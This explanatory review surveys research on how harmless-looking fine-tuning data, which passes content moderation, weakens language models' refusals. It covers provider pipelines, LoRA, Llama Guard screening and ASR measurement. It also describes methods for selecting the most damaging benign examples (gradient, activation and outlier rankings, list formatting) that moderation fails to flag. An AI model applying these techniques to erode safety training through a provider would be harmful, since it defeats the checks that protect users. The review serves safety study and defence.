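# Harmless-looking fine-tuning data that passes content moderation yet weakens a model's refusals

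## What happens when a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing machine-learning model on a smaller dataset. Several developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have offered it as a service. A customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, the company, called a fine-tuning provider, trains its own model on them, and the customer pays to use the result. As of January 2024, the companies that offered or had announced such a service included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024).

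Developers have usually trained the models on offer to refuse harmful requests (such models are called aligned). Fine-tuning can undo part of that training. This is expected when the customer's file is full of weapons instructions, and providers commonly screen uploads for such material (content moderation). But *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that models also refused fewer harmful requests after training on popular datasets that were not assembled for a harmful purpose.

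*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives one example of how harmless datasets can differ in their effect on refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model from Meta, refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After training on a collection of everyday instructions and answers, it began to lay out a plan. After the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead, it still refused. Both datasets count as harmless data because their instructions and responses contain no harmful content, regardless of how training on them affects the model.

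### From upload to deployment

The customer first prepares a file of pairs, each containing an instruction a user might type and the response the customer wants the model to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten pairs and recommends starting with fifty good ones, so these files can be very small compared with the original model's training data. The customer then uploads the file, picks a base model and starts the fine-tuning job.

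The provider typically first checks the training data for harmful content. According to Microsoft's documentation as of March 2025, a job failed if the check found harmful content above a set severity, and Microsoft told the customer which categories were at fault, such as violence or self-harm. Training then takes minutes or hours. The provider may test the new model before releasing it, as Microsoft did by evaluating it for harmful responses. The customer then gets an identifier for the new model and sends it requests over the provider's interface (API), as with the original. The weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, never leave the provider.

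While the job runs, the customer can watch a few metrics, mainly how well the model predicts the desired responses. After the job succeeds, the customer can also test versions of the model saved earlier in training. OpenAI advises customers to set aside part of their dataset beforehand and evaluate the new model on it. This is a good way to measure whether the model has learned the task, but it is nearly useless for detecting lost refusals, because a harmless dataset contains no harmful requests to test the model with.

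### What training does to the weights

These jobs use supervised fine-tuning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to any whole response. For each instruction-response pair in the customer's file, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the response, given the instruction. The less likely the model was to produce that response, the higher the loss. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the total loss over the file.

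It does so in small steps. The gradient of an example gives the direction and size of the change in the weights that the example calls for. Strictly, it points the way the loss rises fastest, so training moves the opposite way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $z$ is one instruction-response pair, $\ell$ is the loss on that pair, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of pairs.

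This formula has no term for harm or refusal. Each training step makes one set of responses more likely, and because the same weights produce all of the model's answers, it also changes how the model answers requests that aren't in the training file. Customers usually want this, since a model that learns a house style from fifty letters should also use it in new ones. How far the change extends, and whether it affects harmful requests, depends on the combination of example and model.

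Changing every weight for every customer is expensive, and the provider would have to store a full copy of the model each time. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, which researchers in this field use heavily. It freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W_0$. The model then computes with $W_0 + BA$. A matrix in GPT-3 can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. Hu and colleagues found that the thin matrices could be as narrow as one or two numbers across, and at a width of two they hold about 49,000 numbers in total. For GPT-3 as a whole, the stored file for one adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

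Freezing the weights does not keep the refusals safe. The product $BA$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first, but from the first training step on, it changes the output of every layer it is attached to, for harmful requests as well as others. Cao and colleagues saw refusals weaken with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Where refusals come from, and how a classifier labels an example

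Pretraining on vast amounts of text teaches a model to continue text but does not reliably teach it to refuse requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods developers use to add refusals afterwards: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, including refusals; preference optimization, which trains the model towards the better of two responses; and reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that human or AI raters prefer. Meta, for example, used instruction tuning and repeated rounds of reinforcement learning on safety data to give Llama-2-Chat its guardrails.

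Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, stored in the same weights that a customer's fine-tuning job adjusts. It is also imprecise, since aligned models sometimes decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault known as over-refusal. When Wang and colleagues gave an aligned Llama model 200 ordinary instructions, it refused 3% of them.

A moderation classifier is a separate model with its own task, and Llama Guard is a well-documented example. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) built it by fine-tuning a small Llama 2 model on prompts and responses that Meta's in-house testers had labelled by hand. Its input contains the task (assess the user's message or the model's), a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, and the conversation. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by a line listing the codes of the violated categories.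 The classifier's probability for that first word serves as a score. According to *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Microsoft's catalogue entry for a later version, the operator sets a threshold to turn the score into a yes-or-no decision.

A provider can check each training pair twice, once for the user's message and once for the response. Under the rule in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, an operator using Llama Guard 4 submits the message alone to check the message, and submits both together to check the response, because the message supplies context. Wang and colleagues audited their datasets with an earlier Llama Guard and counted a pair as harmful if the model flagged either half.

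The classifier's label depends heavily on the list of categories it is given. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the correct label to "safe", so that the classifier would learn to apply only the listed categories. Meta's list also forbids specialised medical, legal and financial advice, so a clinic's careful dataset of medical answers could fail the check. The same file would pass if the operator removed that category. Under any policy, the input does not include the model that the provider is about to train, so the classifier gives a prompt-response pair the same label whichever model the pair will be used to train.

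### Three kinds of customer

Most customers who weaken a model's refusals presumably do so by accident. Qi and colleagues imagine someone who builds an educational chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original model's alignment and takes no further precautions. This customer sees the uploaded file, the training figures and the new model's answers to whatever requests they try. They have no reason to try harmful requests, so they may deploy the model without learning that its refusals have weakened.

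Another customer might search a large harmless dataset for the examples that do the most damage and upload only those. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, studied this selection, partly to find out which data had caused a loss of safety. They used a model's gradients or internal activity to compare each candidate with known harmful or safe responses. This requires access to the model's weights, which a provider's API does not give. Anyone can get the weights of an open model, however, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they used. The examples they selected with it also weakened some other models, so withholding the weights protects a provider's model only partly.

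The customer can also write the data. Wang and colleagues altered harmless instructions so that a particular aligned model became more likely to refuse them, but kept the ordinary helpful answers. To guide the changes, they needed the probability that the target model assigns to a stock refusal. This doesn't require access to gradients, but it does require more than a chat window shows. They worked with open models, which provide that probability. A cruder method requires no access to the model's internals. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples by hand, none containing toxic wording, and used them to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's public API.

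A file of harmless pairs looks much the same whether the customer weakens the model's refusals by accident or on purpose, so the provider cannot infer the customer's purpose from it. The provider can still see more than anyone else, because it has the file, the original weights, the gradients and the finished model. The purpose matters for what the provider does next. An accidental customer would welcome a warning and probably drop the offending examples, whereas a deliberate one would use the warning to improve the next attempt.

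### Datasets, tests and judges

The experiments use a fairly small set of public datasets. Cao and colleagues distinguish instruction-style training data, which covers many kinds of everyday requests, from task-style data, which trains one skill. Alpaca and Dolly are the first kind, and GSM8K is the second. The test sets contain harmful requests that an aligned model should refuse. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses DirectHarm4.

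| Name | Use | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | training | About 52,000 general instructions with answers that an OpenAI model generated |
| Dolly | training | About 15,000 instructions and answers that employees of the software company Databricks wrote |
| GSM8K | training | Several thousand grade-school mathematics word problems with worked solutions |
| Tulu 3 | training | A large open mixture of instruction data from the Allen Institute for AI, including some examples that teach refusal |
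| AdvBench | test | 520 harmful instructions |
| HarmBench | test | Several hundred harmful requests, for comparing attacks and defences on a common footing |
| HEx-PHI | test | 330 requests from Qi and colleagues, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit |
| DirectHarm4 | test | 400 harmful requests in four categories where fine-tuned models proved especially likely to comply |

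Researchers usually summarize a model's responses to a test set with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. They use the term even when nobody is attacking the model. The simplest way to judge the responses is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", counting a response as a refusal if it contains one and as a success otherwise. The main alternative is to use a second language model with a scoring guide. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 give each response a harmfulness score from 1, a refusal or a turn towards something acceptable, to 5, full help with the harmful request. Researchers then report the average score or the share of responses that got a 5.

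The keyword method and GPT-4 can score the same response in opposite ways. Qi and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, and it wrote an article concluding that no such link exists. The keyword method counted this as a successful attack because the response contained no refusal phrase. GPT-4 gave it a harmfulness score of 1 out of 5, and the human reviewers' judgments were closer to GPT-4's. In another case, a model gave real help with smuggling drugs onto commercial flights. The keyword method recorded a refusal because the answer contained the word "illegal", which was on its phrase list, while GPT-4 gave the answer a 5.

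The errors don't necessarily cancel out over a whole test set, and their net direction varies. After Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, 45% of its responses had no refusal phrase, but the judge gave only 32% a score of 5. After they trained it on ten openly harmful examples, 77% had no refusal phrase and 89% scored a 5. In one set of runs by He and colleagues, the keyword ASR was 94.6% and the share of 5s was 71.0%, so at least 23.6% of the responses contained no refusal phrase but didn't fully help with the harmful request.

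A provider can't tell from a mean harmfulness score alone how many answers were fully harmful. Wang and colleagues report one model with a keyword ASR of 94%, meaning that 94% of its responses contained no refusal phrase, and a mean harmfulness score of 2.47 on a scale of 1 to 5. If every response without a refusal phrase had been fully harmful and the rest had scored 1, the mean would have been about 4.8. So the model had largely stopped using refusal phrases, but many of its answers were only mildly harmful or not harmful at all, though some did score 5.

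A phrase count can easily mistake a deflection (a lecture, or a safe alternative to what the user asked for) or incoherent text for a success. Cao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having two judge models sort responses into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. For the models trained with LoRA, the judges, which came from different companies, agreed in 98.7% of cases on whether an answer complied. This suggests that the judgments are consistent, although both judges could make the same mistakes.

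## Does ordinary harmless data weaken refusals?

Ordinary harmless data usually weakens refusals to some extent, but the measured effect ranges from almost none to a model that answers four out of five harmful test requests. Much of the later work starts from experiments that Qi and colleagues ran in 2023 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained both models on Alpaca and on Dolly, and tested each model on HEx-PHI before and after training. The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, was the same in both tests, so it can't explain any change in refusals.

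Training on Alpaca raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo fully helped with (a harmfulness score of 5, the maximum) from 5.5% to 31.8%, and training on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. When Qi and colleagues attached an image encoder to the Llama model and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about pictures, the share rose from 0% to 18.8%. Openly harmful data does much more damage. Training on a hundred harmful examples brought the share to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama.

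Refusals weakened most for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. With only 30 requests per category, this pattern could be chance in a single test, but it appeared in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training covered some categories better than others, or that the imbalance comes from the pretraining text. They tested neither explanation. Because the loss varies by category, the average over a test set depends on which categories it includes, and DirectHarm4 includes only vulnerable ones.

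### Newer results that seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues needed a baseline for their own filtering method, so they drew 10,000 random examples from Alpaca and 10,000 from Dolly and trained three open models on them without any filtering. They then counted harmful answers to DirectHarm4, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The ASR of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 11.00% to 61.75% after Alpaca and to 80.50% after Dolly. Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the same model, went from 12.75% to only 23.75% after Alpaca, yet reached 79.00% after Dolly. Zhang and colleagues report this contrast without explaining it. (Some of their figures need caution. The three ASRs for a third model, Qwen2.5 7B, after Dolly match a row for Llama 3 to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.)

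Wang and colleagues got a very different result in October 2026. They trained three models on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, as a control for data they had written themselves. After training, the mean harmfulness scores on AdvBench were 1.00 for Qwen3 4B, 1.04 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.13 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 1.01 before training. With a mean of 1.13, at most about 3% of the responses could have been fully harmful.

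Two groups trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples from nearly the same source. One group's model lost most of its refusals, while the other's refusal rate hardly changed.

### Testing the explanations

The two experiments differ in the amount of data, the test, the judge and the training method. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing two of these differences. It kept the model and dataset fixed, and varied the number of examples and whether training changed all the weights or only LoRA's small added matrices. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on Alpaca.

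| Experiment | Examples | Weights trained | Test and judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000, cleaned | LoRA | AdvBench, Gemini 3 Flash (mean score, 1–5) | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | LoRA | DirectHarm4, Llama Guard 3 (ASR) | 11.00% | 26.25% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | LoRA | DirectHarm4, Llama Guard 3 (ASR) | 11.00% | 61.75% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 | LoRA | HEx-PHI, GPT-4o mini (ASR) | 6.20% | 2.40% |
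| Guo and colleagues | 5,000 | LoRA | HEx-PHI, GPT-4o mini (ASR) | 6.20% | 44.80% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 | all | HEx-PHI, GPT-4o mini (ASR) | 6.20% | 75.40% |
| Guo and colleagues | 5,000 | all | HEx-PHI, GPT-4o mini (ASR) | 6.20% | 71.20% |

With LoRA, which both Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used, the amount of data made a large difference. A hundred examples did no measurable harm, while 5,000 removed many of the refusals. Zhang and colleagues' own runs show the same pattern for Llama 3.1. But more data doesn't always do more damage. Llama 3 had an ASR of 36.75% after training on 1,000 Alpaca examples and 23.75% after 10,000. Larger datasets also meant longer training, because both groups went through each dataset a fixed number of times, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Wang and colleagues varied the length alone, on Llama 3.2 3B. More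 than three times as much training on the same 1,000 examples left the AdvBench score at 1.04.

Full fine-tuning on a hundred randomly chosen examples was enough to weaken the Llama model's refusals, and 5,000 examples weakened them no further. Qwen2.5 7B behaved similarly, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 63.60% after a hundred examples, although with LoRA even 5,000 examples raised its ASR only to 9.09%. Guo and colleagues also tried first training the Llama model on 256 examples of refusals, which lowered its ASR to 0%. After full fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples, that model's ASR was 85.70%, higher than without the extra safety training. A low ASR before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing afterward.

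The measured ASR also depends on the test. After training on 10,000 Alpaca examples, Zhang and colleagues' Llama 3.1 model had an ASR of 61.75% on DirectHarm4, 47.50% on HarmBench and 34.48% on HEx-PHI. HarmBench is the only test that Wang and colleagues also used. After 1,000 Alpaca examples, Zhang and colleagues' model gave harmful answers to 14.00% of the HarmBench requests, up from 9.50% before training. The corresponding model in Wang and colleagues' control had a mean score of 1.69, so at least 17% of its responses must have scored above 1, and at most 17% can have scored 5. Wang and colleagues don't give a HarmBench score from before training, so it's hard to say how much of this the training caused. Still, I see no real contradiction between the two papers at 1,000 examples. The 61.75% figure comes from ten times as much data and from DirectHarm4, a test on which fine-tuned models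 do badly.

Training settings account for some of the rest. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of the loss to poor settings. Better settings cut unsafe responses, counted by keyword matching, from 16% to about 5%. Qi and colleagues had already found that larger training steps, and steps computed from fewer examples, generally did more damage. Guo and colleagues' most striking numbers may be inflated because their full fine-tuning used a step size that Qi and colleagues had called aggressive for an older Llama model. The evidence on repeated passes through the data conflicts. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, cite one group that saw slightly less harm with more passes and another that saw more harm. Gentler training doesn't entirely remove the effect. Hawkins, Rawal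 and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, in two ways on the same English data. Its ASR on SORRY-Bench, a test of 440 harmful requests, rose from 30.2% to 65.5% in the main run and to 44.1% in the milder one.

A few harmful examples in "harmless" datasets could well contribute to the larger figures, but they can't explain the whole effect. Llama Guard flagged 0.6% of Wang and colleagues' cleaned Alpaca data. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 would contain about sixty flagged examples, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten openly harmful ones to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. But Guo and colleagues' sets of a hundred would contain fewer than one flagged example on average at the same rate. Hawkins and colleagues inspected their English training data by hand to make sure that nothing in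 it touched on safety, and the ASR of some models still rose sharply.

### The effect in other languages

Most of these experiments used English for both training and testing. In a study that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Hawkins and colleagues tested whether the results carry over to other languages. They generated 1,000 English instruction-response pairs modelled on Dolly and translated them into eight languages, from Chinese and Spanish to Irish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on one language at a time. Including repeated runs and variations, they evaluated 357 models.

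The direction of the effect varied by model and language. In English tests, the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 34.5% to 38.4% after training on the English data and to 50.5% after training on the Hindi translation. The ASR of Qwen3 0.6B fell from 83.2% to 69.8% after English training and to 36.5% after Hindi training. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed after English training, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had. An English-only test would have missed this increase, since most of the non-English training made Gemma more likely to refuse in English.

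Translation quality could explain some of the variation. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training data inaccurate, and the Irish-trained models often behaved differently from the rest. For the other languages, the figure was 2% or less, and Hawkins and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and the effect on refusals.

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, found a similar blind spot. They trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model from Cohere, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. A classifier called Qwen3Guard judged the model's answers to 291 harmful requests in each language, and, unusually, they had people check the classifier. The share of Korean answers it flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while they detected no change in English. Leaving out the Korean training data made no detectable difference, which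 rules out badly written Korean examples as the main cause.

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing whether they came from the original or the fine-tuned model. All three found a rise, but their figures of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points were smaller than the classifier's 14.1. One author had also read Korean answers under the same conditions and found no statistically clear rise. The classifier probably reacted in part to the fine-tuned model's style, because it also flagged more of that model's Korean answers to harmless requests than of the original's, by 5.5 percentage points.

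This correction comes from one classifier and one main model, so it may not apply elsewhere. But Zhang and colleagues used a similar classifier, and their figures may be too high for the same reason. The large effects would remain after a similar correction. Even 40% of their fifty-point rise for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca would be twenty points.

### Lost refusals or a damaged model?

A model that has become worse at everything can produce misleading safety scores. It may comply less because it no longer understands requests, or a judge may mistake its nonsense for harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should therefore measure what the model can do as well as what it refuses. Experimenters often choose their datasets and stopping points arbitrarily, but the version whose safety matters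 is the one a customer would keep, which is normally the one that best does the job they trained it for.

Researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on tasks with checkable answers, including GSM8K, ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). After each pass through the data, they measured accuracy on the task and gave the model 1,840 harmful requests. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two and then declined, while accuracy kept improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Guard flagged 5.1% of the original model's answers and between 3.6% and 7.8% of those from the most accurate fine-tuned versions, depending on the task. This suggests that a customer who trains a model of that size well on a narrow task may lose few or no refusals.

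The method leaves the question open for general instruction data such as Alpaca and Dolly, which account for most of the large losses above. Alpaca has no answer key, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues couldn't select its most accurate version in the same way.

Some of the apparent losses in their experiments were false alarms. After training on ARC, Llama Guard flagged 48.7% of answers from the most accurate version of Qwen3 4B, up from 27.0%. But models trained on ARC had often learned to answer everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe. It also flagged a Llama model trained on BoolQ for replying "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying evidence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a separate language model, because high values can reveal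 such answers.

They also scored the same models with different tests and judges, and the conclusions sometimes reversed. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers much less often than before on SORRY-Bench, but more often on another set of harmful requests. For the smallest Llama model, one judge's count of harmful answers fell during training while another judge's count of compliant answers rose. A small change in a single score, in either direction, is therefore weak evidence.

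Capability scores also affect how to interpret Guo and colleagues' results. They tested their models on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam across many subjects, on which guessing yields about 25%. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 68.64% to 27.97%, which is so close to guessing that customers would have little reason to deploy the model, whatever it refuses. With LoRA and the same data, the score fell only to 65.30%, while the attack success rate rose to 44.80%. This second model is more worrying for a provider because a customer could find it useful and deploy it.

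General damage to the model doesn't explain the Korean results either. Nikkumbh and colleagues made random changes to Tiny Aya's weights, as large as those from fine-tuning, and detected no increase in flagged Korean answers. In a separate experiment, they trained the model to write one-sentence news summaries. The summaries became closer to the reference versions, partly because they got shorter, but the share of flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points. The model's answers to general instructions got somewhat worse, so there was some damage, but a customer who checked only the summaries would have seen an improvement.

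## Can a few harmless examples be chosen that do far more damage?

The experiments above trained models on whole datasets or random samples, so each result averages over examples that may differ greatly in their effect. He et al. (2024) made the first systematic attempt to find the most damaging examples. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the hundred harmless examples they selected did about as much damage as a hundred openly harmful ones. Other researchers have since found similar effects in models of similar age, but the evidence for newer models is mixed.

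### The most damaging hundred

He and colleagues first used keyword matching to remove openly harmful entries and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. This made it less likely that a ranking would succeed just by finding harmful entries the datasets' makers had missed. Keyword matching is crude, but when Wang and colleagues later ran Llama Guard on a set of the 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples, it flagged none.

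He and colleagues ranked the remaining examples by their similarity to a few harmful requests with full answers. They made one ranking from the model's internal activity and another from its gradients. The gradient ranking also favoured examples that were unlike refusals of the same requests. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top hundred examples from each ranking and tested it on AdvBench. Their attack success rate (ASR) counts only responses that a GPT-3.5 judge scored 5. The table shows the mean ASR over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

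| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| Top 100 by internal activity | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| Top 100 by gradient | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

Before training, the attack success rate was 0%. A hundred openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8% (3.0), slightly less than the best Alpaca selection did. The keyword count does not show this gap (95.3% for the harmful examples and 94.6% for the selected ones), so the two sets seem equally damaging.

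Results for the random baseline varied across its five draws with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, and the 71.0% is far outside that range. The Dolly result is less steady, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points, so two runs could easily differ by twenty points. The best results for the two datasets also come from different rankings, and a provider could not have learned from the experiment beforehand which ranking to trust.

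Fine-tuning on a hundred selected Alpaca examples did more damage than fine-tuning on the whole dataset of about 50,000. We would expect this if a small part of the data does most of the harm and the rest dilutes it. But He and colleagues used different training settings for the whole dataset, so dilution may not explain the entire gap.

The gradient ranking needed refusals as well as harmful answers as references. When He and colleagues used only harmful answers, the hundred lowest-ranked Dolly examples, supposedly the safest, produced an ASR of 47.9%, while the top hundred produced 4.9%. Adding the refusals corrected the order, with 53.3% for the top hundred and 17.5% for the bottom. The corrected ranking separated Alpaca examples even better, with 66.5% for the top and 3.8% for the bottom. But Dolly's bottom hundred did no less damage than a random hundred, so a low rank did not guarantee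 safety.

The choice of harmful references also mattered. The figures in the table come from references about illegal activities. When He and colleagues used references about hate speech instead, the ASR from the top hundred Alpaca examples fell from 66.5% to 40.2%.

### Lists and mathematics

He et al. read the selected examples and found many lists and math problems. In the ranking of Alpaca examples by internal activity, all of the top examples were lists or bullet points. The gradient ranking gave a more varied set that changed with the reference examples. With illegal activities as the reference, 45 of the top 100 examples asked for a list, and with hate speech, 32 were math problems or unit conversions. In Dolly, about half of the top examples had answers that began as a list.

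He and colleagues then tested the two formats without ranking the examples. Fine-tuning on a hundred random list examples from Alpaca gave an ASR of 39.4%, and a hundred random mathematics examples gave 56.3%, against 13.0% for a random mixture. Lists might do more damage because of what people tend to list, so the researchers also took random examples and changed only the layout of the answers, turning them into lists. The ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, which suggests that layout alone could cause much of the damage on this model.

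He and colleagues could measure usefulness as well as safety with GSM8K, because its mathematics problems have right or wrong answers. Fine-tuning on a random hundred problems gave an ASR of 41.0%. The top hundred by gradient gave 53.4% and the bottom hundred 19.4%, while accuracy on new problems was similar, at 21.0% and 19.2%. He and colleagues see this as a sign that one could keep the useful data and leave out the dangerous part. I think the result supports this only weakly. The original model already solved 18.4% of the problems, so neither set taught it much, and the bottom hundred improved it by less than one point. The ASR for the bottom hundred also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.0 points. The activity ranking was backwards on GSM8K, with an ASR of 18.3% for its top hundred and 47.3% for its bottom hundred.

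Fine-tuning on mathematics doesn't weaken every model's refusals. The Llama 3.1 model that Cao and colleagues trained on school mathematics still refused to plan a bank robbery. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 GSM8K examples as a control, and the trained model's mean harmfulness score on AdvBench was 1.06.

But some of the same material turns up in a much larger search. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ranked all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. Among the highest-ranked fifth they found arithmetic word problems, direct coding tasks and records of failed attempts to use a software tool. They call these possible sources of lost safety. A high rank shows that an example's gradient resembles those of unsafe responses, but measuring how much damage each type does would require separate training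 runs.

### Selection without harmful references

A method that depends on harmful references will give different results with different references, as the hate-speech test showed. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) used no harmful references in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. They looked instead for statistical outliers, meaning examples that call for unusually large changes to the model's weights. They reasoned that safety training leaves a model in a state that ordinary safe text fits well, so an example that calls for large changes is more likely to move the model out of that state, even if the text is harmless.

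Their first ranking mostly found very short answers, which made up more than 90% of the selected examples. Training on them weakened refusals, but it also taught the model to be brief. Asked to recommend an addictive medicine, one model trained on one-word answers named a drug and stopped. Guan and colleagues measured usefulness with MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates answers to 80 ordinary questions out of 10. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 5.40, and the models trained on the first selections scored about 1.6. Few customers would keep such a model. (He and colleagues had run into the same preference for short answers and had rescaled the gradients to counter it.)

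Guan and colleagues then changed the ranking to favour longer answers. The table compares the results on HEx-PHI and MT-Bench, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Harmfulness, Alpaca | Harmfulness, Dolly | Usefulness, Alpaca | Usefulness, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 | 3.61 | 2.91 |
| 100 outliers, favouring longer answers | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.85 | 3.48 |
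| 100 selected with He and colleagues' method | 3.52 | 3.40 | 4.06 | 4.01 |

The outliers did about as much damage as a hundred openly harmful examples, which gave a harmfulness score of 3.55. The outliers also made the model less useful than the original, but random examples did too, so most of that loss seems to come from this kind of training in general. The two selection methods did similar damage, and the main advantage of the outlier method is that it needs no harmful material to start from.

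The damage from outliers also lasted longer. Guan and colleagues took models they had already weakened and trained them further on ordinary clinical questions. The models that had started with outliers ended with harmfulness scores between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the training settings, compared with 1.62 to 2.13 for those that had started with He and colleagues' selection. A model trained only on the clinical questions scored 1.31. A customer who builds on an already fine-tuned model could therefore inherit its weakened refusals. Guan and colleagues also measured more harm when they mixed a few outliers into a larger ordinary dataset than when they used ordinary data alone.

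They conclude that most existing defences fail against this selection, but their results are more encouraging. Content moderation did fail, since Llama Guard and two similar classifiers flagged none of the hundred outliers, although they caught 91 to 95 of a hundred openly harmful examples. But adding as few as five safe examples to the training data lowered the harmfulness score, and adding more examples of explicit refusals lowered it further. They also tested Lisa, a method that alternates between the customer's data and safety data during training. Lisa did little when many of the safety examples were neutral answers, but when the safety data consisted of refusals, the harmfulness score fell to between 1.01 and 1.52. That is a large improvement, but a model that refuses everything would also score 1, so the low scores don't show that the models were still useful.

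### Does the effect last on newer models?

He and colleagues selected their examples with Llama-2-7B-Chat and then trained three other models on the same Alpaca examples. The effect carried over but was smaller. On the original model, the top hundred by internal activity raised the ASR 58 points above the random baseline. The difference was 43 points on Llama-2-13B-Chat (71.8% against 28.8%), 31 on Llama 3 8B (57.0% against 25.9%) and 15 on Google's Gemma 7B (49.3% against 34.2%). The difference shrank partly because random examples did more damage to these models than to the original one.

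Guan and colleagues also found that outliers chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat weakened four models from other families or generations, as well as larger Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Qwen2 7B had a harmfulness score of 3.22 after fine-tuning on outliers, compared with 1.63 after fine-tuning on random examples.

These models are all from 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reran the test with a top-100 selection from Alpaca on three somewhat newer models. The table gives the mean harmfulness scores.

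| Model | AdvBench: ordinary Alpaca | AdvBench: top 100 | HarmBench: ordinary Alpaca | HarmBench: top 100 | SORRY-Bench: ordinary Alpaca | SORRY-Bench: top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 2.24 | 1.36 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.19 |

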